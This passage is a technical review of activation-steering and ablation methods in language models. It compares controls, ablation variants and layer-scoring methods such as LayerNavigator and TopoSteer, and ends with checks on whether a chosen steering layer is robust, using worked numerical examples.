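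The study tests one direction well, but it doesn't show that layer 40 was the best source. Jalal-Kamali chose the layer from the accuracy of a linear classifier, which was roughly flat from layer 36 to layer 76, and describes layer 40 as the middle of this plateau, though it is close to the start. The study didn't ablate directions from other layers for comparison or check the KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Applying the full selection rule to the same data would show whether ablating a direction from another layer removes more of the remaining questions.

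### What a random direction controls for

The random-direction control makes it much less likely that the model's behaviour changed simply because ablating any direction at 80 layers disturbs it. Removing the random direction changed the wording of 42 of 50 answers in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, yet clarifying questions were about as common as before. Jalal-Kamali takes the changed wording as evidence that the random ablation had a real effect on the model.

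Ablating the random direction was probably a much weaker intervention than ablating the difference-of-means direction. A random direction in the model's 8,192 dimensions typically captures about 1/√8192, or 1.1%, of an activation's length. A difference-of-means direction can capture far more, because activations are known to vary along it. Matching the lengths of the two vectors doesn't help, since ablation ignores length. The changed wording also isn't strong evidence that the two ablations disturbed the model equally. The model always picked its most likely next token, so a small disturbance that flips one close choice can change everything after it.

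A tougher control would remove a direction that affects the model's output for some other reason. The researcher can shuffle the labels, randomly assigning each text to a contrastive set, and recompute the difference of means. A direction for an unrelated behaviour, such as formality, can also serve as a control. The researcher can also choose control directions whose removal causes about the same KL divergence on neutral prompts as removing the sycophancy direction. If only removing the sycophancy direction reduces sycophancy, general disruption is no longer a plausible explanation.

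One control direction also can't show how much results vary by chance. If the real direction has a larger effect than each of 20 control directions, the probability of this happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The real direction was selected as the best of perhaps 155 candidates, and even the best of 155 useless directions will look better than a typical one. A fair comparison therefore repeats the whole selection on shuffled labels and compares the two selected directions.

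### Behaviour that appears after the first token

The log-odds measure depends on how the answer begins, but many behaviours appear later. A sycophantic reply might begin with "This poem has a clear theme", just as an honest one could, and call the poem a masterpiece only later. Ablating the right direction would then leave the log-odds unchanged, and the rule would discard that direction.

The log-odds measure can also fail for refusal. Arditi and colleagues describe an answer that opened with a standard refusal phrase and then complied. They used the log-odds only to filter prompts and choose a direction, then evaluated that direction by having the models write answers of up to 512 tokens and scoring the full text. A direction that changed only the opening would do badly in that evaluation, but the evaluation doesn't recover good directions that the selection rule had already rejected.

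One way to reduce this risk is to end the prompt partway through a reply, for example at "Overall, your poem is", so that the next word reveals the verdict. Another is to write one flattering and one honest reply to each prompt and compare the total log-probability that the model gives to each. A persona trait with no typical wording may require shortlisting perhaps ten candidates by a method that takes less compute, then having a judge read full answers, as in the study of clarifying questions.

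The KL condition has the same blind spot, since it covers only the first token of the reply. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) uses a broader measure, which averages the divergence over every token of a response:

(1/T) Σ KL(t), summed over the T tokens of the response

Both versions of the model read the same text, written by the unmodified model, so their predictions can be compared at each token even if the ablated model would have written something else. This takes little extra computation, because a transformer can process all the tokens of an existing text in a single run. The limit of 0.1 doesn't carry over, because many tokens in the middle of a sentence are almost certain whatever the intervention, and they pull the average divergence down. A researcher who switches to this measure needs a new limit, perhaps based on the divergences that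 control directions cause.

### Finding where the direction acts

Ablating a direction at all layers shows whether the model depends on it, but not where the model uses it. The layer where the direction was computed doesn't show this either. A direction computed at layer 14 might first affect the answer at layer 19, when attention uses it. Where the model uses a direction doesn't matter for choosing what to remove, but it matters for explaining the behaviour or deciding where to steer.

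After choosing the winning direction, a researcher can find which layers use it by ablating it from layer k to the end of the model, for each k. The ablation should work as well as removing the direction everywhere while k is below those layers, and stop working once k is past them. If the effect is complete up to k = 16 and gone by k = 22, the model probably uses the direction between layers 16 and 21. With 32 layers and 32 prompts, this takes only 1,024 short runs.

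### Zero is not the usual level

Because zero may not be a component's ordinary level, Siu and colleagues also test a version of ablation that replaces the component with its mean on the texts that don't show the behaviour. If μ is the mean activation of those texts, the formula is

x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx + r̂r̂ᵀμ

In the toy model from the opening section, r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and non-sycophantic text has an average component of 2 along r̂. Ablating the activation (5, 0) to zero gave (3.2, −2.4). Ablating it to the mean adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) to that result, which gives (4.4, −0.8).

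Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to calculate how much of a signal an ablation removes. They studied single neurons in four models that judged statements true or false, but the arithmetic works for any component. Take a pair of texts with components a and a′, where a belongs to the text being changed. Let m be their midpoint and Δ = a′ − a. Setting the component to a value v gives a dose of

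λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the text unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two texts, and −1 gives the text its partner's value. In the toy model, the average sycophantic text has a component of 7 and the average non-sycophantic text has 2, so m = 4.5 and Δ = −5 for the sycophantic text. Setting its component to 2 gives a dose of −1. Setting it to 0 gives −1.8, so ablation to zero pushes the text well past the non-sycophantic average. Only setting it to 4.5, a dose of 0, would remove the signal without replacing it with the opposite one.

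Ablation to zero also changes some candidates' components more than others, because each direction has its own usual levels. One candidate may score better than another in the selection rule partly because its normal range is further from zero. These differences can also affect the KL condition. On neutral prompts, ablation to zero moves the average component from 2 to 0, while ablation to the mean leaves it at 2. In the worked example, the layer 20 direction might have failed the KL condition, with a divergence of 0.16, only because its normal level is far from zero. Repeating step 3 with ablation to the mean would test this.

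It isn't clear that ablation to the mean is better in practice. Siu and colleagues divide each method's improvement on its target by its unintended changes elsewhere. For reducing bias, ablation to zero had the better ratio in all three models. For reducing hallucination, ablation to the mean did better in two of the three. But they ablated to zero at all layers and to the mean only at the source layer, so the differences could come from the replacement value, the location, or both.

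### Compensation by other parts of the model

Even when an ablation removes the right amount, other parts of the model can partly offset it, which is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an attention head, one of the units in a layer's attention part, that directly contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. Ablating a direction at every layer doesn't prevent self-repair, because later layers that can no longer write along r̂ can still push the answer back toward the original along other directions.

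Ahmad and colleagues found that some later components already oppose the signal in the unmodified model, and they argue that this compensation is therefore not a reaction to damage. When they weakened the signal, the opposition weakened roughly in proportion, so the answer changed less than expected. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. They selected these components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the whole model. They also tested only one task and read only one answer token.

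If sycophancy directions have similar opposition, the log-odds after ablation understate how much each direction contributes. This matters mainly for judging whether a direction is necessary, since someone who only wants less sycophancy needs to know only the net effect. A large drop in sycophancy is good evidence that the model relies on the direction, but a small drop may mean either that the direction was unimportant or that the opposition to it disappeared at the same time.

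## Scoring layers without running the intervention

Testing 32 layers one at a time is feasible, but testing combinations of layers quickly becomes impractical. There are 32 × 31 × 30 / 6 = 4,960 ways to choose three of 32 layers, and trying each on 50 questions would take 248,000 model runs at a single steering strength. In *LayerNavigator*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) score layers instead, arguing that steering at one layer brings only limited improvement and that searching over sets of layers takes too much compute.

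A researcher can score each layer using only the activations collected to compute the directions. Running the model once on each text gives the activations at every layer, so scoring 32 layers takes no further runs. The researcher can then steer at the layers that score highest. However, the activations come from the unsteered model. They can show how clearly a layer separates two sets of texts, but not how adding a vector will affect later layers.

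### The discriminability index

The discriminability index, written d′, measures how well the two contrastive sets separate along a direction, relative to the spread within each set. The researcher projects every activation onto the unit direction r̂, which turns it into one number, and calculates

d′ = |m(P) − m(N)| / √((s²(P) + s²(N)) / 2)

where m is the mean of a set's projected values and s² is their variance.

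Suppose that at layer 10, two sycophantic texts have projected values of 5 and 9, and two non-sycophantic texts have 0 and 4. The means are 7 and 2 and both variances are 4, so d′ = 5/2 = 2.5. At layer 20, the means are 10 apart but both variances are 64, so d′ = 10/8 = 1.25. The difference-of-means vector is longer at layer 20, but the two sets overlap more. Multiplying every activation at a layer by the same number leaves d′ unchanged, so the residual stream's growth with depth doesn't distort the comparison.

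Braun found that behaviours with better separation along the direction were easier to steer reliably. That comparison covered 36 datasets at one fixed layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, so it couldn't show whether d′ helps in choosing a layer. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Predictable Steering*, using five multiple-choice behaviour datasets and the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and report that d′ reliably identified the best steering layer. In datasets with a high d′, the position of a generated token's activation on the line through the two means also predicted whether steering had worked on that example. These predictions were best at the layers where d′ was highest.

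This evidence is encouraging but narrow. If the five behaviours all steer best at about the same layer, as the seven behaviours did in the 2023 sweep of Llama 2, then finding the best layer for all five is only slightly stronger evidence than finding it for one. A harder test would use behaviours that steer best at different depths and judge written answers as well as multiple-choice ones.

A high d′ can also reflect a difference other than the intended one. If the sycophantic answer is always A, d′ will be high wherever the model represents the letter clearly. Small samples can also inflate d′ when researchers compute it from the same texts as the direction, as they often do. Suppose activations vary equally and independently in 4,096 dimensions, and someone splits 500 unrelated texts at random into two sets of 250. The two means differ slightly by chance in every dimension, and the direction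 combines all these differences, so d′ on those texts is about √(2 × 4,096 / 250) = 5.7, although on new texts it would be close to zero. Real activations vary mostly in far fewer dimensions, so the inflation is smaller, but it could differ between layers and change their ranking. Computing the direction from half of the texts and d′ from the other half avoids this.

### LayerNavigator adds consistency to separation

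LayerNavigator gives each layer the score

S = D + C

where D measures discriminability and C measures directional consistency. D is the share of the variation along the direction that comes from the gap between the two sets:

D = B / (B + W)

Here B is the variation between the sets and W is the variation within them. For sets of equal size, D equals d′² / (d′² + 4), so a d′ of 2.5 gives a D of 0.61 and a d′ of 1.25 gives 0.28. D therefore ranks layers in the same order as d′ if both measures use the same activations. LayerNavigator rescales every coordinate to a standard spread beforehand, which can change the order.

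C is the average cosine similarity between the differences of individual pairs and the mean difference:

C = (1/n) Σ cos(δᵢ, r), summed over the n pairs

where δᵢ is the activation for the text in pair i that shows the behaviour, minus the activation for the one that doesn't. If two pairs have differences of (4, 3) and (4, −3), the mean is (4, 0), each cosine is 0.8, and C is 0.8.

Giving D and C equal weight is a convention, and it can make the ranking depend mostly on C. D levels off as separation improves, so raising d′ from 4 to 6 only raises D from 0.80 to 0.90. When the sets are well separated at most layers, differences in C can easily outweigh these small differences in D.

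Multiple-choice data can lower C for a reason unrelated to the behaviour. As with the answer letters discussed earlier, balancing Yes and No answers cancels the effect of the words in the mean but not in individual pairs. C would therefore be higher at a layer where the words affect the activations less, even if another layer represents the behaviour equally well. When Nguyen and colleagues, who developed TopoSteer, examined the pair differences for six traits in a Llama model, the 700 differences for each trait formed two groups of 350, one for each answer word, at all 32 layers.

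Sun and colleagues report that LayerNavigator improved alignment with the target behaviour more than existing selection strategies. However, scoring layers separately ignores how they work together. Neighbouring layers usually have similar scores and similar directions, so the top three may be adjacent, as when LayerNavigator chose layers 21, 22 and 23 for conscientiousness in Qwen2.5 3B. Adding all three directions then resembles adding one of them at three times the strength. LayerNavigator's choices can also be unstable. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) found that rewording the texts moved the top-scoring layer by up to 17 positions.

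### TopoSteer measures how far the differences spread

TopoSteer ignores the two sets of activations and looks only at the differences between pairs. It treats each difference δᵢ as a point and joins the points with a minimum spanning tree, which is the set of straight links that connects them all with the smallest total length. The layer's score is that length:

L = Σ w(e), summed over the links e in the tree

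where w(e) is the length of a link. For the three points (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), the possible links have lengths 3, 4 and 5. The tree uses the two shorter ones, so L = 7. The method's name comes from topology, where the same sum is called total persistence.

Moving all the points by the same amount doesn't change the tree, so the mean of the differences, which is the steering direction itself, affects the score only through an earlier rescaling step. TopoSteer first rescales every coordinate, as LayerNavigator does, and a larger gap between the two sets shrinks the rescaled differences and slightly lowers the score.

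Two invented layers show how LayerNavigator and TopoSteer can disagree. Each layer has four pairs of activations, and the two activations in each pair are negatives of each other. For example, the difference (5, 0) comes from (2.5, 0) and (−2.5, 0).

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Differences | (5, 0), (3, 0), (4, 1), (4, −1) | (7, 0), (1, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3) |
| Mean difference | (4, 0) | (4, 0) |
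| D | 0.970 | 0.780 |
| C | 0.985 | 0.900 |
| LayerNavigator score, D + C | 1.955 | 1.680 |
| TopoSteer score, L | 4.24 | 12.73 |

LayerNavigator chooses layer A and TopoSteer chooses layer B, although the steering vector is the same at both. These choices are based on calculations that leave out the rescaling step. With rescaling included, LayerNavigator's scores are 1.76 for layer A and 1.55 for layer B, and TopoSteer's tree lengths are 6.7 and 8.9, so the two methods still disagree.

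Nguyen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the two means stay fixed while the individual texts spread further from them, L always rises and D always falls. The two scores therefore measure different things, but the proof doesn't establish which is better for choosing a steering layer.

Why a wide spread should help is unclear. Steering adds the same vector to every activation, so it ought to work best where the pair differences resemble one another. Braun's comparison of datasets supports this. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that if the pairs split into two clusters, the gap between them can inflate the score at a layer where the mean represents neither cluster. They suggest checking what share of the total length comes from the longest link.

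The way the differences change with depth may explain this. At the first layer of Llama 8B, texts ending in Yes and No differ in little more than those words, so the differences form two tight clusters. The clusters spread out at later layers, probably because the model has begun to combine the answer with the question. A long tree might therefore indicate layers where the model has processed what the answer means. But the tree would also be long wherever the differences vary with the topic of the question, even if that variation is unrelated to the behaviour.

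### How much the scores improve on a random choice

Nguyen and colleagues compared the selection methods on six traits, including conscientiousness and self-awareness, in five Llama and Qwen models. They used about 700 pairs per trait to compute the directions and scores, and 100 other questions to measure steering. Every method used the same vectors at a strength of 1, so only the choice of layer differed. The random method's layer was drawn from the middle third of the layers. The researchers also tested a variant of TopoSteer that scales every pair difference to unit length before building the tree.

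These are the average probabilities of the answer that matches the trait when steering at one layer:

| Model | Unsteered | Random | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7% | 70.5% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 72.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 8B | 77.6% | 80.0% | 79.7% | 81.3% | 83.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3% | 63.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% | 64.9% | 71.8% |
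| Qwen 7B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 83.1% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.2% | 83.2% |

For Qwen 7B, every method, including random choice, scored between 85.6% and 85.9%, so these results don't favor any layer-scoring method on that model. The choice mattered more for Llama 8B. In the conscientiousness test from the opening section, the layers where steering had little effect were early ones, while steering at layer 15 improved the result. The unsteered model scored 82.1% on this trait, compared with 81.9% for a random layer, 85.3% for LayerNavigator's choice and 87.1% for the unit-length variant's choice.

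The paper describes TopoSteer as beating LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one tie and four losses, across five models with one, two or three steered layers. Ten wins matches the results for the unit-length variant, and also the results of taking the better variant in each comparison. The standard version of TopoSteer won only seven, tied one and lost seven, and its average across all 15 was 78.9%, compared with LayerNavigator's 78.8%.

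The success of the unit-length variant fits poorly with the theory behind TopoSteer. Nguyen and colleagues argue that LayerNavigator's consistency term misses something important because it doesn't account for the lengths of the differences. The unit-length variant doesn't account for them either, yet it did better than the standard version.

Most of that variant's advantage also comes from one model, Qwen 3B. The variant averaged 81.5% across the 15 comparisons, 2.7 percentage points more than LayerNavigator, but only about half a point more when Qwen 3B is excluded. For conscientiousness in Qwen 3B with three steered layers, the variant chose the last three layers, 33 to 35, and scored 84.9%. LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.6%, far below the unsteered model's 69.4%.

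A score near 50% suggests that the steered model may have been giving the same answer to almost every question, since Yes and No match the trait equally often. Reducing an existing bias towards one answer could explain part of the improvement at the last layers. Suppose a model is biased towards Yes, so that it gives the matching answer a probability of 98% when that answer is Yes and 50% when it is No, for an average of 74%. A constant push towards No that cancels this bias would bring both probabilities to 88% without making the model any more conscientious. Reporting separate scores for questions whose matching answer is Yes and those whose matching answer is No would show whether this happened.

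The results for D alone are also evidence against relying on d′. Averaged over all 15 comparisons, choosing layers by D gave 77.1%, slightly less than the 77.5% from random layers in the middle third. Hundia and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a different model and datasets. Because of the rescaling step, D here also may not rank layers exactly as d′ would. Still, these results are a reason to check that d′ does better than choosing a middle layer.

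None of these scores measures damage to the model's writing. On the alliance-building task, Qwen 32B had a perplexity of 3.8 before steering. Steering at the three layers chosen by the unit-length variant raised the probability of the matching answer from 92.0% to 94.7%, but it also raised perplexity to 16.8. Steering at random layers gave a probability of 92.3% and a perplexity of 4.2. A high-scoring layer should therefore be checked for side effects before use.

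Avoiding steering runs doesn't always save much time. Nguyen and colleagues compared standard TopoSteer with W2S-Multi, a method that learns which layers to use from steering results. W2S-Multi averaged 81.3% and took about 16 minutes per model for all six traits, while TopoSteer averaged 78.9% and took about 8. W2S-Multi also chooses layers separately for each prompt, which may explain some of its lead. For short multiple-choice tests like these, running the intervention is often practical. Scoring layers without steering is more useful when each trial requires long written answers or when there are many sets of layers to compare.

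### Reading the answer through the output matrix

The previous scores test whether two sets of activations differ. The Linear Accessibility Profile (Billa, 2026, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*) tests whether the right answer can already be decoded from a layer using the model's own output matrix. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers.

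The main score in the profile is the share of prompts for which the correct next token comes out on top:

A(l) = (number of prompts whose top token at layer l is correct) / (number of prompts)

Suppose, ignoring normalisation, that the output matrix has the row (1, 0) for "France" and (0, 3) for "Spain", and the prompt is "Paris is the capital of". At one layer the activation is (2, 1), which gives "France" a score of 2 and "Spain" a score of 3, so the top token is wrong. At a later layer the activation is (4, 1), which gives "France" 4 and "Spain" 3, so the top token is right. If the correct token ranks first for 28 of 100 prompts at the later layer, A is 0.28 there.

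Billa tested this on five kinds of completion: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as days of the week, word changes such as opposites, and analogies. For each kind, Billa chose one target answer, such as "November" for sequences. The steering direction was the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the other prompts. Billa added the direction to the other prompts' activations at each layer and measured how much the target's probability rose.

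In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, A was zero for all five kinds of completion up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering effects followed a similar pattern. Billa reports rank correlations of 0.63 to 0.92 between A and the steering effect across layers, but the paper's comparison of four models gives 0.66 to 0.93.

Much of this correlation comes from depth. Both A and the steering effect increase towards the end of the model, so any quantity that rises with depth would correlate with the effect. For Gemma, the pooled rank correlation was 0.78, while the linear correlation after controlling for layer number was 0.51. The two measures aren't perfectly comparable, but the drop is large. For geography alone, the controlled correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

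A much simpler rule does nearly as well as the profile. These are the increases in the target's probability, in percentage points, from steering Gemma at different layers:

| Completion | Best layer | Highest A | Second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Word changes | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

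Always choosing the second-to-last layer gives the same result as the profile for three of the five and loses at most 1.8 points on the others. The profile's column also excludes the last layer, which the profile would otherwise choose for geography, losing almost the entire effect. The directions for word changes and analogies came from only four and three target prompts, so those results are less certain than the correlations suggest.

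The experiment gives stronger evidence against using trained classifiers to choose a layer. A logistic regression classifier separated the target prompts from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at its most accurate layer raised the probability of the sequence target by only 0.4 points, compared with 35 at the best layer. In more than 2,000 dimensions, a classifier can nearly always separate two small groups. The classifier did better on arithmetic, where steering at the layer it selected gained 11.3 of a possible 13 points.

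A more accurate reading of the layers can also lead to a worse choice of layer. The tuned lens is a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, and it detects answers at earlier layers. The layer it scored highest matched the best steering layer for geography, but steering at its highest-scoring layer gave only 47% of the best effect for sequences and 8% for analogies. According to Billa, this happens because the model itself never applies the correction, so a direction that only the tuned lens can detect has little effect on the output.

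The profile may be more useful for deciding whether a concept is worth steering. Billa built 25 further tests with two possible answers each, such as Europe or Asia. For the 23 or 24 that gave steering results in each model, Billa compared the concept's highest A with its largest steering effect. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models, partly because some concepts had values close to zero on both measures. Among concepts with an A above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B, but it was still at least 0.84 in the other three models. Billa suggests not attempting difference-of-means steering if A is below 0.05 at every layer.

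### Why late layers may suit facts better than behaviours

The best steering layers for the five kinds of completion in Gemma were 22 to 24. A cap at 80% of depth, like the one in the refusal selection rule, would exclude all of these layers because it rules out layer 21 and above. The two approaches conflict because they use different definitions of success.

In a factual completion, the researcher wants the model to write a particular word, such as "Paris". Near the end of the model, few layers remain to transform an added direction r, so the new token scores are approximately the old scores plus the output matrix times r. If that product gives "Paris" a high score, adding r will make the model more likely to write "Paris". When Billa steered Gemma towards Paris on prompts about London, steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris, while steering at layer 13 changed nothing.

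This also suggests scoring each direction by the target token's rank when the direction is multiplied by the output matrix. For the continent test in Gemma, the target ranked third among roughly 256,000 tokens, and steering raised its probability by 20 percentage points. For odd and even numbers, the target ranked below 13,000th and steering raised its probability by less than one point, even though A reached 0.27. The second case shows that the correct answer can be available at a layer even when the difference of means doesn't point towards it.

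Sycophancy has no single correct token, and the depth cap is meant to exclude directions from late layers that only promote a word such as "Yes". To change the content and tone of a whole reply, a direction probably has to reach layers that still determine what the reply says and can turn the direction into different words in different contexts.

In the fine-tuning experiments by Minder and colleagues, projecting the directions through the output matrix gave the most readable results at the last layer, but steering worked best in the middle layers. Choosing a layer by readability would have led them to one where steering worked less well.

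Part of the conflict might come from unequal steering strengths. Billa added each layer's raw difference of means, which could be much smaller relative to the residual stream at layer 13 than at layer 22. Repeating the factual tests with each vector scaled to the same fraction of its layer's residual stream would show whether the middle layers can't steer these answers. To score layers for behaviours, Billa suggests replacing the one correct token with a set of suitable tokens, or combining the scores over several steps of a reply, but leaves systematic tests to future work.

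### Comparing activations or token vectors

*COSMIC* (2025) compares internal activations by cosine similarity instead of checking whether the output contains expected words. For sycophancy, a researcher could add a candidate direction to neutral prompts and measure how similar the resulting activations are to those from prompts that invite flattery. This takes less work than a full behavioural test because nobody has to list typical flattering phrases or judge written answers, but it still requires running the intervention.

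The comparison has to use layers after the intervention. Adding the difference of means at a strength of 1 makes the neutral average equal to the flattering average at the intervention layer, so every candidate would get a perfect score there. Even at later layers, similar activations don't guarantee similar behaviour, because a large component that all prompts share can dominate the cosine similarity.

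Token embeddings offer a way to rule out layers at the other end of the model. The 2025 study of steering vectors in reasoning models, which the section on comparing layers described, calculates

e(l) = max cos(r(l), E(t)), taken over all tokens t

where E(t) is the embedding of token t. For a toy direction of (3, 4) and two tokens with embeddings (4, 3) and (−4, 3), the cosines are 0.96 and 0, so e is 0.96. A high value at an early layer suggests that the direction mostly reflects particular words in the texts, which would explain why steering there fails to change how the model reasons.

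For late layers, the equivalent check uses the rows of the output matrix instead of the embeddings. A high value suggests that the direction mainly promotes one token, which is a good sign for a factual completion but a reason for caution with a persona trait. Neither check can rank the layers in between, because a direction that resembles no token may represent something abstract or may just be noise.

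### When the scores disagree

Disagreement between scores often shows what kind of difference a layer contains. If d′ is high but C is low, the two sets separate well on average but individual pairs differ in other ways, and the first thing to check is whether the pairs split by answer word. If L is high and C is low, the differences are widely scattered, so a single vector may work poorly for some prompts. A layer near the end of the model with a high A is promising only if the goal is to change a specific word.

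It is safest to use the scores only to shorten the list of layers to test. Taking the top three layers from each of three scores gives at most nine candidates. With 50 questions and both signs, testing them takes at most 900 short runs, compared with 3,200 for the full sweep. Including a few randomly chosen layers from the middle third adds few runs and shows whether the scores pick better layers than random choice does. Robertson and colleagues similarly used the agreement between pair differences to narrow their search.

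A researcher with many behaviours to steer in the same model can first test the scores on a few of them, by running full sweeps and calculating the rank correlation between each score and the measured effect across layers. A score is worth using for the remaining behaviours if its top layers steer better than a fixed layer chosen from the same sweeps. A high correlation isn't enough, because any score that rises with depth can correlate strongly with the effect when steering also improves with depth.

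## Checking that the chosen layer holds up

The best score among many candidates usually overstates that candidate's true effect. Suppose a researcher tests 125 candidates, from 25 layers and five token positions, and all have the same true effect. Each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 log-odds, which is about what averaging over 32 prompts gives if results for single prompts have a standard deviation of 2.8. The largest of 125 such errors is on average 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so the best score is about 1.3 log-odds too high. This error is larger than the gap of 0.8 between layers 14 and 17 in the earlier example of five candidates.

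Errors in the candidates' scores are correlated because researchers test every candidate on the same prompts and neighbouring layers have similar directions, so an unusual prompt moves many scores together. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the exaggeration in the winner's score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve it to about 0.65. The exaggeration is also smaller when one candidate is far ahead, because noise then rarely changes which candidate wins.

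### Why the final test needs a third set of prompts

Write the measured effect of candidate k as

m(k) = θ(k) + ε(k)

where θ is the true effect and ε the error. Choosing the candidate with the largest m favours candidates with a large θ, but also those with a lucky ε. The winner's error is therefore positive on average, and measuring it again on the same prompts would repeat the same luck. On new prompts, the measurement is θ(k) + ε′(k). The new error played no part in the choice, so it averages zero.

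A researcher therefore needs one set of texts for computing directions, a second for choosing among them and a third for measuring the chosen direction's effect. The third set can be larger than the second without much extra compute. Testing 125 candidates on 32 prompts involves 4,000 combinations of candidate and prompt, while testing the chosen direction on 128 prompts adds only 128 and halves the standard error to 0.25. If the researcher dislikes the result on the third set and picks another layer, that set has become part of the selection, and the new choice must be tested on fresh prompts.

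In the study of clarifying questions, Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 using all 100 prompts, including those later used for testing. This probably did little harm, since many layers scored about equally well and the ablation effect was large. With so few prompts, it would be cleaner to choose the layer using one half of the prompts, test it on the other half, and then swap the halves.

### Five checks, in order

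The first three checks might change the choice, so they should use only the first two sets of texts. The last two checks need new material.

1. Compute the direction from two random halves of the contrastive texts. A low cosine similarity between the halves means that much of the direction is sampling noise.
2. Resample the data, repeat the selection and count how often each layer wins. If layers far apart take turns winning, the choice is fragile.
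3. Steer at the two layers on either side. If the effect vanishes at both, the chosen layer is probably a fluke or a bug.
4. Reword the contrastive texts and the test prompts. If the effect disappears, the direction may depend on particular phrases.
5. Ask for written answers instead of multiple-choice ones. The choice has failed if steering changes the letter but not the writing, or makes the writing incoherent.

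For the first check, treat each half's direction as the true difference, of length s, plus sampling noise of length n. In thousands of dimensions, noise is usually almost perpendicular to the true difference and to the noise in the other half, so the cosine between the halves is

c = s² / (s² + n²)

Using all the texts halves n², so the full-sample direction has a cosine of about √(2c / (1 + c)) with the direction that unlimited data would give. If c is 0.5, this cosine is about 0.82.

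The directions from Jalal-Kamali's two halves had a cosine of 0.82 with each other. The formula then gives an estimated cosine of about 0.95 between a direction from all 100 prompts and the true direction. The ablation tests used the half-sample directions, for which the estimate is √0.82, or about 0.91. Removing a direction with that cosine would leave about 42% of the true direction's length, which may be one reason some clarifying questions survived. Ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, gave a direction that separated unseen prompts about as well but had a cosine of only 0.29 between the halves, so good classification is weak evidence that a direction is stable.

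Using more texts makes the direction much more stable. Braun and colleagues found that directions from 5 to 30 samples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 had cosine similarities above 0.99 with one another. Large random draws from one dataset share many texts, which raises the cosine similarity, so comparing directions from two separate halves is a stricter test. Their comparison of seven prompt formats also showed that even a very stable direction can depend on the format, so the effect of rewording the prompts needs a separate check.

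The second check costs almost nothing if the researcher has saved the effect of every layer on every selection prompt. They draw prompts at random with replacement until they have as many as before, average the saved effects and note the winner. Resampling the contrastive texts as well is a fuller test, but it changes the directions and so requires new steering runs. Pairs should stay together. These are invented counts from 100 resamples for two behaviours:

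| Winning layer | 9 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0 | 38 | 41 | 21 | 0 |
| Formality | 45 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 40 |

Layer 14 is the best layer in fewer than half of the sycophancy resamples, but the best layers in the others are next to it, so any of the three is a reasonable choice. For formality, the resamples select layers 9 and 22 about equally often. The two layers may still work equally well, so the researcher should also record how much weaker the effect is at each resample's best layer than at the best layer on the full data.

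If a neighbouring layer fails the third check with its own direction, adding the chosen layer's direction at that layer shows whether the direction or the location caused the failure.

The last check should include two or three runner-up layers as well as the chosen one. If a runner-up changes written answers more than the chosen layer does, the multiple-choice test may have selected a layer that is good for changing which letter the model picks. Switching to the runner-up is another selection, so it needs another set of prompts.

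### Rewording the texts moves LayerNavigator's choice

In their June 2026 study, Le and Le tested how rewording affects both steering and the choice of layer. They used five Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters. The six personas were conscientiousness, self-awareness, following a religion, self-improvement, building alliances and maximising impact. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, with 800 for computing directions, 100 for validation and 100 for testing.

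They compared four ways of finding a direction:

- the difference of means;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the line along which activations vary most;
- the weights of a linear classifier;
- ODESteer, which learns a score for activations and moves each one towards a higher score in small steps.

One rewording tool replaced words with synonyms, another also introduced typos, and the third masked words and had a language model fill them in. All three searched for the changes that most reduced the steered model's probability of giving the target answer while keeping the meaning similar. These rewordings are therefore close to worst cases, and ordinary users' rephrasing should do less damage.

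Rewording the test questions weakened steering in nearly every setting. With difference-of-means steering for conscientiousness in Qwen3 14B, the average probability of the target answer fell from 87% to 21%. The drop is this large partly because the search kept changing the wording until the probability fell below 30% or it ran out of changes. A better measure is how often steering helps compared with the unsteered model on the same question, which fell from 90% of questions to 41%. This may also overstate the problem, since the search picked wordings on which the steered model did badly.

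To test the choice of layer, Le and Le reworded all the texts used to compute directions, found new directions and ran LayerNavigator again. Their full results include shifts larger than the 17 positions mentioned earlier. These are the average and largest shifts across the 30 combinations of model and persona, with each combination averaged over the three rewording tools:

| Method for finding directions | Average shift | Largest shift |
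|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 4.8 layers | 11.3 layers |
| PCA | 9.6 layers | 20.0 layers |
| Classifier weights | 5.2 layers | 21.0 layers |
| ODESteer | 4.1 layers | 15.7 layers |

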